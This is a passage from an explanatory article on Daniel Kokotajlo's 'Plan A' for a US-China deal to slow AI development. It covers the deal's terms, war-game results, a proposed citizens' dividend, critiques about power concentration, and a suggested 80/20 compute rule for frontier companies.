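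The United States would give up its lead in methods but keep its lead in compute. Davidson thinks even this gives away too much. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would be much stronger than before, and he thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. Kokotajlo says negotiators could change the terms to favour the United States more.

Within each country, most people have a reason to want a deal, because they would lose influence if someone else controlled superintelligence. The exceptions are the president and the heads of AI companies. The plan needs their agreement most, but they might hope to control superintelligence themselves. Kokotajlo tells them that they could easily lose a struggle for control, or start a world war.

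His team has run about 100 war games, in which players often agreed to shut AI down after a disaster, usually too late. He takes some hope from this and from the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union became allies out of necessity after Hitler's invasion. Both cases suggest that governments can cooperate suddenly, though in both something terrible had already happened.

### When the plan works but wealth still concentrates

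A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that ordinary market competition could produce extreme concentration of power without superintelligence, and wanted the plan to cover in more detail a world in which AI stops improving itself. In Plan A's scenario, hardly anyone has paid work by the late 2030s, so workers would lose their bargaining power despite the slowdown, as they do in the Apex AI scenario.

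Under the plan, governments charge for the right to add compute and robots, and use the money to fund a citizens' dividend. The dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The scenario's growth assumptions are extremely optimistic. A footnote gives the increase in world output in the 2030s as "200x orders of magnitude", which must mean 200 times, as a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suspected.

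Kokotajlo thinks that the dividend would spread economic power and that competition among many AI companies would hold down their profits. But the dividend, like any income from the state, would leave people dependent on the government's goodwill. Kokotajlo promises only that power will be less concentrated than under the other plans, not that it will be less concentrated than it is today.

### Regulating the United States first

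Since publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo has come to agree with part of a critique by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The scenario assumes that the United States can't regulate AI until China does the same, although many Americans already want regulation whatever China does. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate AI at home first, then propose the deal if China races ahead.

He suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, instead of perhaps half for each. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Officials could check compliance without understanding the research. The rule would narrow the gap between insiders and the public by slowing progress and by making more compute available to customers, which would also lower prices.

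He doesn't expect China to gain much, because its companies copy American methods, train on the outputs of American models and probably benefit from spying. Slowing American companies would then slow Chinese ones too. This argument is plausible while China is behind, but less so as it approaches the frontier and has to find more of its own methods.

Kokotajlo also wants the law to give the government clear authority over AI without giving all of that authority to the president. For example, the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress could oversee the president's decisions. He says this needs more research. Of the three bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to his 80/20 rule.
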